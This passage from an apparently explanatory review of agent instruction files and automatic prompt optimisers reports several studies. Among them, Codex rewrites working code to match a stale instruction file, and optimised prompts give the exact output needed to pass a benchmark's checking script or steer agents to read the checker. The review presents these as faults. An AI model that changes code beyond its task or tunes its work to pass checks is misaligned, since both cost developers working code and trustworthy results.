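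Its most useful result concerns a one-sentence warning in the AGENTS.md file of opshin, a compiler, that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per task, down from 3.7 without it, and its running time fell by 23%. This result is also tentative, because it comes from five tasks and an analysis that Khatri had not planned. Codex showed no such change in running time.

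Khatri suggests that the two earlier studies disagree because each used tasks that were moderately difficult for a different agent. That could explain different success rates, but Lulla and colleagues did not measure success rates. Khatri also describes the ETH study as a study of Claude agents, but three of its four agents ran other models.

The opshin warning suggests a simpler explanation. An instruction to test more makes runs longer, while a warning about a slow test suite makes them shorter. A comparison of runs with and without an AGENTS.md file would group the two together, so its averages will depend on which files are in the sample.

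### What a model leaves out of its draft

A generated instruction file can cover the expected topics and still lack what the developers cared about. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, gave GPT-4o-mini a list of 16 topics and asked it to write instruction files. The list raised the share of topics covered from 18.7% to 82.8%. The researchers also added three example files to the prompt and compared 278 of the resulting sections with what the developers had written. Of these sections, 19.4% preserved the developers' intent in full, 61.2% preserved part of it, and the rest lacked the content.

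GPT-4o-mini was an old model by then, and it was given only a short summary of each repository, so it couldn't infer many of the missing requirements. A current agent that reads the code would do better on build commands and directory structure. It still couldn't find rules that only the developers know, and an instruction file is most useful for recording those.

The best content may also depend on the model that uses it. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had two models draft 310 instruction files with different combinations of content, then rebuild five tiny Python libraries from them. Gemma 4 had its best partial results when the files described the functions, while GPT-5.4 succeeded completely most often when they gave step-by-step instructions for rebuilding. Rebuilding a library from scratch differs greatly from ordinary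 maintenance, so the result provides little evidence about which sections a normal project needs.

### When the file is out of date

An instruction file can also become wrong without anyone noticing. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and all the existing code used another, such as `print` instead of logging. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project.

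The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the code in 79 of 80 runs, but in those runs it still followed the file 86.2% of the time. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote the existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu blame how the two sources reach the model. The harness presents the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output lower so that malicious text in a web page can't take control of the agent. The outdated line still ranks as an instruction, even though it actually describes old code.

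When the user's own instruction file included one sentence with instructions to follow the existing code wherever it conflicted with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. No agent rewrote working code. In all of these projects, the documentation was out of date. But if a team has just decided to move from `print` to logging, the existing code is out of date, and the same sentence would make the agent keep using `print`.

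Projects that use several agents have more text to keep current. In the census of popular repositories, 2,388 had both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md. In most of them, one file pointed to the other, but 598 kept two files with their own content. Shanto and colleagues found different guidance in 16.1% of 386 pairs of matching sections, though no direct contradictions. In Dawarich, a location-history app, Codex reads AGENTS.md and Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and the two files specify different JavaScript formatters.

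### What belongs in an instruction file

The evidence favours a short file of facts and decisions that an agent could not easily find in the repository. An illustrative one for an online shop might contain five lines:

```
Install packages with uv.
The full test suite takes 25 minutes. While working, run only the tests for the module you changed.
Don't refactor code that the task doesn't concern.
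We are moving from print() to logging. New code uses logging, even next to old code that prints.
If this file and the code disagree on anything else, follow the code and report the difference.
```

The uv and opshin results suggest that the first two lines change what the agent does with almost no overhead. The third has weaker experimental support, but it also spares reviewers from reading unrelated changes. Only the developers can supply the fourth, because the old code shows the opposite of what they now want. The last line limits the damage when somebody forgets to update the file.

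The shop's developers can leave out general advice such as "handle edge cases", as well as a description of the directories if the README has one. They should also avoid absolute wording for anything that has exceptions. For example, "Run the full suite after every change" would contradict the second line and add 25 minutes to fixing a typo.

If a rule must hold every time, an automatic check is safer than a written instruction. In McMillan's sessions, the odds that the agent added the required comment fell by about 5.6% with each additional function it wrote, although not steadily. A script that rejects any function without the comment would catch the omissions regardless of the prompt.

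Few teams can do the thousands of runs needed to learn whether a line raises the success rate by 3 points, but they can more easily check whether it changes the behaviour it was written for. A handful of logged runs may be enough to show that a line isn't working, for example if the agent still runs the full test suite three times per task after the warning. Broader benefits are harder to establish. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reports that after projects adopted agents, code quality declined almost only in those where developers had committed no configuration files, but careful teams may be more likely both to write such files and to review the agent's code.

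## Searching for a better prompt automatically

Claude Code and Codex can draft an instruction file from a single command, but neither checks whether the file helps. In the ETH Zurich tests, such files had no clear effect on success. A prompt optimiser is a program that proposes new prompts, tests them by running the agent on a set of tasks, and keeps the prompts that score best.

### The problem an optimiser solves

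Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, define the problem for any system that calls a language model. If only the prompt may change, the optimiser has to

```
choose the prompt p that maximises  E[ score(p, x) ]
using at most B runs
```

Here x is a task and E is the average over all the tasks the agent might face, including future ones. For a coding agent, the score is 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. B is the maximum number of runs. In each run, the agent attempts one task and the optimiser scores the result.

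The optimiser can't run future tasks, so it estimates a prompt's average score on them from a sample. Every estimate requires running the agent and depends partly on luck. There is no formula for which change of wording would raise the score, so optimisers try different prompts, and the methods differ mainly in how they choose the next one.

#### A higher average or a smaller spread

Under this formula, a prompt with a high average scores well regardless of how much the results change when users phrase their requests differently. The invented numbers below show two standing prompts, each tested with four wordings of the same requests.

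| Standing prompt | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 68% | 52% | 50% | 60% | 20 points |
| B | 58% | 57% | 57% | 56% | 57% | 2 points |

An optimiser that maximises the average score picks A. If its training tasks come only in wording 1, as benchmark tasks usually do, A appears to lead by 12 points. A developer who wants the agent to work equally well for every user might prefer B. The optimiser would pick B if it instead maximised the lowest score across the four columns, or the average minus a penalty for the spread.

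Research on prompt sensitivity has mostly stayed separate from research on prompt optimisation. According to *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026), which concerns medical records rather than code, earlier studies measured prompt sensitivity but did not optimise prompts to reduce it. *The Wording Effect* (2026) criticises optimisers for searching for a better prompt without isolating which property of the wording mattered. The results below are all average scores or counts of repaired tasks, and none of them measures how much performance varies across wordings.

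### From sampling to textual feedback

The first optimisers that used language models worked by trial and error. In APE, from 2023, a model writes many candidate instructions and the program keeps the one with the best score. OPRO also shows the model earlier prompts with their scores, so it can build on the good ones. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of methods that followed. Evolutionary methods such as EvoPrompt keep a population of prompts, which a model mutates and recombines. Methods such as ProTeGi and TextGrad have a model criticise a prompt and then edit it to address the criticism.

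In all these methods, people still write the instructions for the model that proposes the prompts. *SePO* (Tao, Wu and Wong, 2026) lets the search improve those instructions too. On MBPP, a benchmark of short Python functions, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 91.2% of the tasks with a hand-written prompt and 96.2% with the prompt that SePO found. With TextGrad's prompt it solved 90.2%, so a search can also produce a slightly worse prompt than a person does.

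### How GEPA works

GEPA combines evolution with textual feedback, and many later methods borrow from it or compare themselves with it. It works as follows:

1. Divide the training tasks into a feedback set and a selection set, and score the starting prompt on the selection set.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool of candidates and run the agent with it on a small batch of feedback tasks.
3. Give a language model the prompt, the trajectories, the scores and any text from the tests, such as error messages. The model works out why runs failed and writes a revised prompt.
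4. Run the agent with the revised prompt on the same batch, and discard the prompt if the score has not improved.
5. Otherwise, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

The third step uses more information from each run than the score alone. Suppose an agent fixes only one of the two faulty lines in the Django username bug. It scores 0, the same as if it had edited the wrong file. The trajectory shows that the agent stopped after the first match, so the model might add "search for other places that use the same pattern" to the prompt. The model's explanation may be wrong, so the fourth step tests the new prompt.

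#### One selection round

In step 2, GEPA doesn't simply pick the prompt with the best average. The table shows an invented pool of three prompts and their scores on a selection set of four tasks.

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |

GEPA first lists the prompts that reach the best score on each task. These are A and B on tasks 1 and 2, A alone on task 3, and C alone on task 4. It then drops any prompt if another does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. It drops B because A solves everything B solves and also task 3. It keeps C, despite its lower average, because no other prompt solves task 4. A is on three lists and C is on one, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4.

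A greedy optimiser would always pick A. Beam search keeps a fixed number of top prompts. If that number were two, it would keep A and B and drop C, the only prompt that solves task 4. If C solves that task because it tells the agent to read the requirements file, a later revision of C might keep that instruction and solve the other tasks too.

The rule works less well when results vary by chance, as they do with coding agents. If every prompt gives the agent a 20% chance of solving task 4, the agent will solve it with at least one of ten prompts about 89% of the time. GEPA would keep that prompt even though it is no better than the others. Running each task several times would make such mistakes rarer but use up the budget faster.

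#### What GEPA achieved and what it cost

Agrawal and colleagues compared the selection rules on four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B. GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompt, compared with 6.1 for greedy selection and 5.1 for beam search. On six benchmarks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 65.2. MIPROv2, a leading optimiser that also searches for worked examples to include in the prompt, reached 58.7. The six benchmarks cover question answering, fact checking, mathematics, instruction following and privacy, and none involves editing a repository.

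In a separate experiment, GPT-4o wrote small, speed-critical programs for an AMD chip and could refine each one up to ten times after seeing errors. With the original prompt, its programs used an average of 4.3% of the chip's vector capacity. A single prompt from GEPA raised that to 26.9%. The task suits this kind of search because compiler errors and speed measurements give the optimiser detailed feedback. But GEPA searched for the prompt using the same tasks it was trying to solve, so the result doesn't show how well the prompt would work on new ones.

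GEPA's budget for the six main benchmarks averaged 3,936 runs, and it used most of them to score candidates on the selection set rather than to produce feedback. A run on a short question uses few tokens, but 3,936 coding-agent runs on SWE-bench Verified would use nearly 16 billion.

### Two methods made for code

Both methods in this part target models that write a short program from a single description, with no repository to search and no agent loop.

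#### Prochemy: one prompt for every task

*Prompt Alchemy* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prochemy, which searches for one general instruction that a developer can then reuse unchanged. It starts with 20 training tasks, ten from another benchmark and ten that a language model made up. In each round, a model writes ten variations of the current best prompt. The model gets only a general request to improve the prompt and no information about what went wrong. Prochemy tests every variation on all 20 tasks, and the search ends after ten rounds, or earlier if the best score stops rising.

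Hard tasks count for more in the score. Each task's weight is the number of prompts in the round divided by the number that solved the task. In a round of ten prompts, a task that all ten solve has a weight of 1, and a task that only two solve has a weight of 5. This keeps easy tasks from dominating the choice of prompt, since they can't separate good prompts from bad ones. But a task that only one prompt solves has a weight of 10, so a single lucky success can determine the outcome of the round.

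The gains for writing programs from descriptions were small. On HumanEval, which has 164 short Python tasks, Prochemy raised GPT-4o's score from 90.2% to 92.1%, or three more tasks. APE left it at 90.2%, and OPRO lowered it to 89.0%. On a LiveCodeBench subset of 101 newer problems, Prochemy helped GPT-4o solve one more task and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve four more. The paper reports Claude's gain as 30.2% because 17 solved tasks are about 30% more than 13.

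Scores improved more for translating programs between languages. On the AVATAR benchmark, GPT-4o's score rose from 74.5% to 84.1% when translating Java to Python, and from 66.8% to 78.2% when translating Python to Java. A general instruction may help more here because every translation task needs similar care with types, input and output.

Ye and colleagues also claim that the final prompt improves consistency. It does give every task the same instructions. But they measured the share of tasks the model solved on the first attempt, so the results don't show whether success depends less on how somebody words a task.

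#### Rules for rewriting the task description

In *From Failing to Passing*, Akli, Akli and colleagues (2026) change the task description rather than the standing prompt. They reason that if one change of wording can make a model fail, another may make it succeed. Their optimiser, RuleEvol, adapts GEPA's search to find rules for rewording the description.

Each rule has an IF part that describes a pattern in the text, a THEN part that gives a small edit, and often an EXCEPT part for cases where the edit would change the meaning. One rule turns mathematical symbols into plain English, so "1 ≤ N" becomes "N is at least 1". Rules may restate or reorder information but may not add facts. The search starts from six hand-written rules and runs for ten generations. In each generation, GPT-5 mini revises the rules based on which problems they helped or harmed, and the program also tries deleting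 rules or merging two sets. A new set from a revision or deletion must lead to at least one more solved problem than its parent set on a batch of 40.

The full method, DualFix, applies only after the model has failed with the original description. GPT-4o mini first rewrites the description using one failed test, and the model tries again. If that fails too, GPT-4o mini applies the evolved rules to the original description, and the model makes another attempt. The comparison method, Self-Fix, shows the model its own faulty code and the error and gives it one chance to correct the code.

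The table shows how many failures each method repaired. Each row starts from 300 problems.

| Model and benchmark | Failures at first | Self-Fix | Rules alone | DualFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, LiveCodeBench | 194 | 9 | 23 | 39 |
| Codestral-22B, LiveCodeBench | 190 | 15 | 41 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, APPS | 268 | 6 | 22 | 31 |
| Codestral-22B, APPS | 253 | 15 | 35 | 44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, LiveCodeBench | 72 | 20 | 26 | 32 |
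| Claude Haiku 4.5, APPS | 108 | 22 | 30 | 33 |

DualFix repaired about three to five times as many failures as Self-Fix with the two weaker models, but only about one and a half times as many with Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku used the rules evolved for Codestral. DualFix also had two attempts, while Self-Fix had one. Rules alone are a fairer comparison, and they still repaired more failures than Self-Fix in every row.

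It is less clear whether the rules themselves caused the repairs, because none of the comparison methods is an arbitrary paraphrase. If a model solves a problem with one wording in five, any new wording has a 20% chance of repairing a failure. The counts also include only problems the model failed at first, so they can't show how many correct answers the same rewriting would have spoiled. DualFix avoids that harm by rewriting only after a failure, but it needs a test that reveals the failure.

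#### Using sensitivity without removing it

In one LiveCodeBench problem, the program has to add up every number that can be read from consecutive digits of a string. Codestral failed both tests with the original text, which gave the sum in mathematical notation. It passed after the rules turned the limits into plain English and added the sentence "Find the sum of f(i, j) for all valid pairs". The two versions contain the same facts, so this is a case of sensitivity to wording. The method found a wording that worked but did not make the model any less likely to fail on the original.

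A rewriting step could still make the whole system less sensitive if it turned many users' phrasings into one standard form, because the model would then see less variation. Testing this would require running several wordings of each problem with and without the rewriting step and comparing the spread in results. Akli and colleagues instead counted repaired failures.

Their rules would also need changes before use with a coding agent. One rule replaces a required function name with a neutral one, unless the name belongs to an online judge's interface. In a repository, that could turn `UsernameValidator` into "the function" and remove the word the agent needs to search for the right file.

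### Optimising for one repository

Two experiments optimised the standing instructions of real coding agents. GEPA's *Automatically Learning Skills for Coding Agents* (2026) presents gskill, which uses automatic search to write skill files for a particular repository. With these files, a small agent running GPT-5 mini improved from 55% to 82% of tasks resolved on Jinja, a Python library for page templates, and from 24% to 93% on Bleve, a search library written in Go. With the same files, Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 93.9% to 98.5% on Jinja and from 79.3% to 100% on Bleve.

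These gains are far larger than any from the one-command drafts. The makers measured them themselves, on two repositories, but a gain of 69 points is unlikely to be chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 already solved most of the Bleve tasks without help, so the weaker agent may have lacked a few simple facts about the project, such as how to build and test it, which a skill file can supply efficiently.

The company Arize tested its prompt optimiser, Prompt Learning, first on the coding agent Cline and then on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Code attempted training tasks from SWE-bench Lite, the program ran the tests, and a language model explained why each attempt succeeded or failed. Another model call turned these explanations into new rules for the agent.

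Arize split the tasks in two ways. When the rules came from issues in six projects, including Django, and were tested on six other projects, accuracy rose by 5.19%. When the rules came from older Django issues and were tested on newer ones, accuracy rose by 10.87%. The second split resembles the work of a team that uses the same code every day.

Both gains come from only a few tasks. If they are percentage points, the first is seven or eight tasks, since the test set was about half of the 300, and the second is five or six, since that test had at most about 57 Django issues. Identical runs of an agent can differ by that much. Arize also ran the test tasks after every round and used the scores to decide when to stop, so the tests were not fully separate from the search. The results are consistent with a benefit from repository-specific rules, but they are much weaker evidence for it than the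 gskill figures.

### Letting an agent do the optimising

GEPA's search follows a fixed procedure and uses a language model only to write the revised prompts. Several projects in 2026 had an agent run the whole search.

#### One pass over the logs

Singh and colleagues at Microsoft gave Claude Code a file of logged runs and a one-paragraph instruction to write a skill file that would make future runs more accurate and efficient. Claude Code wrote small programs to count failures and tool calls, read the runs that looked unusual, and then wrote the skill file, without making new test runs. In one set of logs, it found that an agent had called the same lookup tool 284 times and that 123 of those calls were exact duplicates. A model that reads only a few runs at a time, as in GEPA, would have trouble seeing this pattern.

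Each optimiser searched for a prompt for GPT-5.4 mini, which ran with its reasoning switched off. The optimisers could use only tasks from one shared pool, and the table shows average success on tasks outside that pool.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | One pass over the logs | GEPA | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks | 56.7% | 83.3% | 74.0% | 68.0% |
| Customer service for a shop | 32.5% | 40.0% | 39.2% | 38.3% |
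| Customer service for a telecom company | 19.2% | 39.2% | 17.5% | 25.8% |
| Spreadsheets | 39.3% | 51.3% | 60.7% | 38.7% |

SkillOpt, another optimiser from Microsoft, makes limited edits to one skill file and keeps an edit only if it improves the score on separate validation tasks. In its developers' experiments, it matched or beat every competitor, including GEPA, in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness, but in Singh's experiments its average gain was about half of GEPA's. A ranking of optimisers from one set of experiments may therefore not apply to another.

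GEPA's small budget may explain part of its weak result. Singh and colleagues gave it 120 runs per search, while the searches in the original GEPA paper used at least 1,839. On the telecom benchmark, which has a pool of 50 tasks, scoring the starting prompt and one new candidate takes 100 of the 120 runs. But doubling the budget there produced the same prompt. When GEPA and SkillOpt also got separate validation tasks, GEPA beat the single pass on two of the four benchmarks and SkillOpt did so on one.

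The single pass cost about $1.60 per prompt, not counting the logged runs, which makes it attractive to a team that already keeps its agent's logs. But it can learn only from behaviour that appears in those logs. Also, none of the four benchmarks requires changes to a code repository.

#### An agent that runs its own experiments

In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the optimising agent run tests as well. Their system, ReASearch, gives the agent tools for drawing training tasks, running a prompt on them, checking the prompt's average score on validation tasks and analysing results in Python. The agent decides when to use each tool and when to return to an earlier prompt. In the logged searches, it often tested a promising prompt on additional tasks before running a full validation. After reviewing the whole history, it chooses or writes a final prompt, which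 may not be the one with the highest validation score.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5 solved 35.6% of the test tasks with the original prompt, 42.2% with GEPA's prompt and 53.3% with ReASearch's. These figures are averages over three searches. Both methods used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the optimiser and could run GPT-5 the same number of times. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, split into training, validation and test sets, so the 11-point lead over GEPA corresponds to fewer than ten tasks. On three mathematics and question-answering benchmarks, ReASearch led GEPA by only 1.3 to 1.8 points. Its advantage may be larger on long agent tasks, where there is more behaviour to diagnose, but one small benchmark isn't enough evidence to establish that.

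#### Changing the whole harness

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, let agents change the tools and control flow of a harness as well as its prompts. Five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each tried to improve a simple harness on four benchmarks. The score was the share of the remaining failures that the new harness removed:

```
gain = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)
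```

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the optimiser's average gain was 0.309 when it started from a harness that solved no tasks and 0.132 when it started from one that solved 24.1% of them. When it started from a version of the OpenCode agent that solved 38.0%, the gain was 0.019, or about one percentage point. A developer who starts with a mature agent should therefore expect a much smaller gain than the headline figures for a simple one.

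Switching to a better harness can also be easier than optimising a poor one. A gain of 0.132 takes the second starting harness from 24.1% to about 34%. Ursekar and colleagues ran five existing harnesses unmodified, and four of them scored higher than that.

Optimisers that edited more parts of the harness tended to gain more, but they also made more changes overall. Those that spent a larger share of their actions reading evaluation results tended to gain less. Only 7 of the 180 main runs requested full trajectories. These findings don't refute GEPA's approach, since nobody randomly assigned optimisers to read more or less, and the short result for each task may have been enough. They suggest that full trajectories are most useful when the short results leave the cause of a failure unclear.

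### Choosing what to optimise and how much to pay

The methods need very different amounts of data and money. A search over a whole harness also changes software that most users don't control.

| Method | What it changes | Feedback it uses | Size or price of one search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prochemy | One general instruction | Passes and failures on 20 tasks | Up to 2,000 generated programs |
| GEPA | System prompts | Trajectories, scores and test output | 1,839 to 7,051 runs in the original experiments |
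| Singh and colleagues' single pass | A skill file | Logs of earlier runs | About $1.60, plus the logged runs |
| ReASearch | A system prompt | Tests that the agent chooses to run | Under $20 |
| HarnessOpt-Bench on Terminal-Bench | A whole harness | Results for each development task, and a validation average | Up to 212 runs of the target agent |

For a team that uses a commercial coding agent on its own code, the instruction file or a skill file is the most sensible layer to optimise. The team controls these files, while the agent's maker may change the system prompt at any time. The largest gains on real coding agents also came from instructions for a single repository. Rules for rewriting prompts suit self-contained programming problems better than requests about a repository.

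The easiest way to start is to have an agent analyse existing logs and propose a few lines for the prompt, which a developer who knows the project can check. A longer search needs tasks with reliable tests. Closed issues from the team's own repository are a good source, as long as the team withholds some of them from the optimiser.

The number of tasks limits how small a gain the team can detect. If it compares the old and new files on 50 tasks, once each, the usual variation between identical runs means it can reliably detect only a gain of at least roughly 15 to 19 points. Four runs per task would lower that threshold to about 8 or 9 points at best. A search that tries dozens of small edits on so few tasks will mostly select edits that had lucky runs, so testing a few substantial changes makes more sense.

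A team that wants an automatic search to reduce sensitivity to wording has to include that sensitivity in the score used to compare prompts. It could write four versions of each training request with the same facts, run the agent on all of them with each candidate standing prompt, and keep the candidate that does best on its worst version. This takes four times as many runs and may gain little with current agents, since a change of style alone had no clear effect in *RealSWE*. Missing information lowered success there, but an optimised standing prompt can't supply a decision that only the user can make. It can at most include instructions on where to look for the answer or when to ask.

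## Testing whether an optimised prompt holds up

A developer who writes a system prompt by hand usually knows why each line is there, as Valente did with Ark's rule about reading a file before changing it. A prompt optimiser keeps a line because scores rose while the line was in the prompt. The line may state a useful fact about the project, but it may also give the answer to one training task, or the scores may have risen by chance.

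Optimisation can therefore replace an agent's dependence on wording that a person chose with dependence on wording that a program selected for one model, one harness and one set of tasks. Nobody knows which words in the new prompt matter, and the gain may disappear if the team switches models or tidies up the prompt. The team can't detect this from the score on the training tasks, because the optimiser selected the prompt for that score.

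### Four tests

A team can check for this by changing one thing at a time: the tasks, then the repository or kind of task, then the model or harness, and finally the wording of the optimised prompt. In the first three tests, it should also run the prompt the search started from, since a harder repository or a better model could also change the results. The invented results below are for a prompt that an optimiser tuned on 50 issues from one Python project.

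| Test | Starting prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks, for comparison | 50% | 70% |
| Held-out tasks from the same project | 50% | 60% |
| Tasks from another project | 40% | 38% |
| The held-out tasks with another model | 65% | 61% |
| The held-out tasks with three paraphrases of the optimised prompt | | 59%, 58%, 47% |

Half of the gain has disappeared on held-out tasks. If the whole gain had disappeared, the optimiser would have fitted the prompt only to its training tasks, and running the other tests would be pointless. Held-out tasks also no longer provide an independent test once a team uses them to choose between prompts, as Arize did when it used test scores to decide when to stop optimising. For a single repository, the newest issues make the best held-out tasks because they most resemble the agent's future work.

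On the other project, the optimised prompt does slightly worse than the starting prompt. Its score drops from 60% to 38%, but the tasks there are also harder, and the starting prompt loses 10 points too. Failing to carry over to another project matters much more for a general system prompt than for one repository's instruction file, because such a file should contain facts that are useless elsewhere.

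The new model scores 61% with the optimised prompt, a point more than the old model did, but it scores higher without the prompt. A team that looked only at the 61% would wrongly conclude that the prompt still helps.

The paraphrases reword the optimised prompt but keep its content. Two of them do about as well as the original, while the third scores 13 points lower, so the team should compare the texts to find what caused the drop. The rewriter may have dropped an instruction by accident, or the agent may depend on a particular phrase. It is better to find such a phrase early, because colleagues will eventually edit the prompt. However, 50 tasks run once each are far too few to establish most of the gaps in this table.

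### Three optimisers and ten new tasks

In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested what happens to an optimised agent when new tasks arrive. All three work at RELAI.ai, which makes one of the optimisers they compared. They gave each optimiser 200 runs to improve the same GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. They then added 10 new hard tasks with longer time limits and tested the optimised agents on all 22. In a second round, each optimiser had another 200 runs to improve its agent on the full set.

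GEPA, which revises prompts after reading failed runs, could change only the system prompt. Meta Harness uses a coding agent, here Codex, to edit the harness's code. RELAI-VCL can edit prompts, tools and code, and it rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve.

| Agent | First 12 tasks, after round 1 | 10 new tasks, after round 1 | All 22 tasks, after round 1 | All 22 tasks, after round 2 |
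|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 62.5% | 50% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 35% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 70% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 65% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

The scores on the new tasks alone can be calculated from the columns on either side. Wang and colleagues instead summarise each agent by the average of its other three scores, which is 76.4% for RELAI-VCL, 66.0% for GEPA, 64.6% for Meta Harness and 58.7% for the original agent. Two of those three scores come from tasks the optimiser had used. This is why GEPA ranks above Meta Harness, although GEPA's agent succeeded half as often on the new tasks.

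GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and to 195 in the second. The 103-line version contained a general checklist and lessons for three training tasks, which it listed by name. The lesson on setting up a web server gave the required file's name and probable folder, and told the agent to read the script that checks the result. These details don't help an agent design a DNA assembly, which is one of the new tasks. The second round kept all three lessons and added two more, one of which gave the exact text that must appear in a statistics program's output to pass that task's checking script.

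The prompt is better evidence of overfitting than the scores. Each agent attempted each task only twice, and across all 22 tasks the agent with GEPA's prompt succeeded in just one fewer of its 44 runs than the original agent. On the new tasks alone, it succeeded 7 times and the original 10 times in 20 runs each, a difference that could easily be chance. Twelve training tasks are also very few for any optimiser, and a larger set would have made task-specific lessons less useful.

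In the first round, Meta Harness made only general repairs, such as detecting more reliably when a command has finished. These helped on the new tasks as much as RELAI-VCL's changes did. In the second round, every candidate it produced was worse than the agent it already had, and its final score comes from one of those candidates. Keeping the earlier agent would have left the score at 68.2%.

RELAI-VCL was the only optimiser whose agent both beat the original on new tasks and improved again in the second round, though the second gain was two runs out of 44. Wang and colleagues credit its rule against breaking solved tasks. The experiment can't show whether the rule was responsible, because no version of RELAI-VCL ran without it and GEPA could edit much less of the harness. Some of RELAI-VCL's edits also suit the benchmark more than ordinary work, because they make the agent look for the checking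 script before it finishes, and a user's repository may not have one.

### Which edits help

A prompt tuned on few examples can perform worse than the original. In *MAGE*, Singh (2026) used a reimplementation of GEPA to optimise prompts for the small model GPT-4o mini on 30 arithmetic problems. With the optimised prompts, the model solved an average of 34.0% of 50 held-out problems across five searches, but 62.4% with the starting prompt. It solved 70.0% with a fixed hand-written prompt that asked for structured step-by-step work, and 46.4% with prompts from MAGE, Singh's extension of GEPA with a memory of earlier searches.

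These numbers should be treated with caution. The starting prompt solved only about a third of the training problems but nearly two thirds of the held-out ones, and Singh does not explain the gap. Singh also notes that the training scores reported as 41.7% are impossible with 30 problems. On a set of logic puzzles, the same GEPA procedure left accuracy unchanged at 79.2%. Even so, the advice Singh draws from the experiment, to try a good fixed prompt first when there are 30 examples or fewer, is sensible.

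*MAGE* also compares kinds of feedback. When the optimising model criticised a prompt without being given any failed answers, its revision cut training accuracy from 33.3% to 16.7%, and the search reverted to the old prompt. An optimiser that received only scores never improved on its starting prompt. Feedback from real failures produced new prompts, but those prompts overfitted. The optimiser therefore needs examples of failures, along with a separate safeguard against writing one rule for each.

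Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, define what has to stay under control:

```
inefficiency = length in tokens × (1 − average scope of the rules)
```

A rule's scope is how relevant it is, from 0 to 1, across the inputs the prompt should handle. In a counting task, a rule to list the items before counting them has a scope near 1, while a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables has a scope near 0. A 100-token prompt with an average scope of 0.9 has an inefficiency of 10, and a 1,000-token prompt with an average scope of 0.3 has an inefficiency of 700. Nobody can measure scope exactly, so the optimiser has a language model sort each proposed correction into general rules, patches for single cases and changes of style, and keeps only the general rules.

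Fu and colleagues tuned prompts on easy puzzles and arithmetic problems with one small model, then tested them on harder or different problems with four other small models. Prompts from the optimiser TextGrad did worse than a fixed request to reason step by step in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and task. When the filter and two controls on length and scope were added, the tuned prompts did worse in only two. Each result averages four searches, so this is firmer evidence than Singh's that optimised prompts can fail on new tasks and models. However, it comes from questions that a model answers in one step.

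#### Twenty thousand edits

In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) analysed the largest collection of individual edits, 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from MIPROv2 searches. For each pair, they recorded how accuracy changed and what the edit had added. They then compared edits with and without a given feature, adjusting for differences in the earlier prompt, such as its length and room for improvement. Four associations between features and accuracy changes remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

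| What the edit added | Kind of task | Difference in accuracy change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Arithmetic | −10.3 |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 |
| Redundant or irrelevant information | Step-by-step manipulation of text | −6.0 |
| Requests to monitor one's own reasoning | Step-by-step manipulation of text | +6.2 |

On the text-manipulation tasks, edits that added words were associated with a gain of 9.7 points, even though edits that added irrelevant material were associated with a loss, so length alone does not explain the harm. In a further 17,708 pairs from TextGrad and GEPA, added length was also associated with a gain, but a much smaller one.

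These are associations in the logs of finished searches, where edits were not assigned at random. An optimiser may add "make sure to" when a prompt is already failing. The models also solved about 97% of the arithmetic problems before any edit, so edits there had far more room to lower accuracy than to raise it. Most of the arithmetic effect came from one of two benchmarks. The results are not enough to tell a coding team which phrases to ban, but they make it less plausible that any kind of edit helps on every task. In these data, asking for brevity was associated with worse results on logic tasks, and Anthropic's length limits may have hurt Claude Code.

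An optimiser can also use information about which examples its last edit fixed and which it broke. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports a small experiment on legal questions in which an average of 3.1 training examples switched between right and wrong each round with this information, and 5.2 without it. Accuracy did not clearly improve. Fewer reversals would still be useful in a coding agent that developers use daily, because they notice when it fails at something it could do last week.

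### Moving to another language or model

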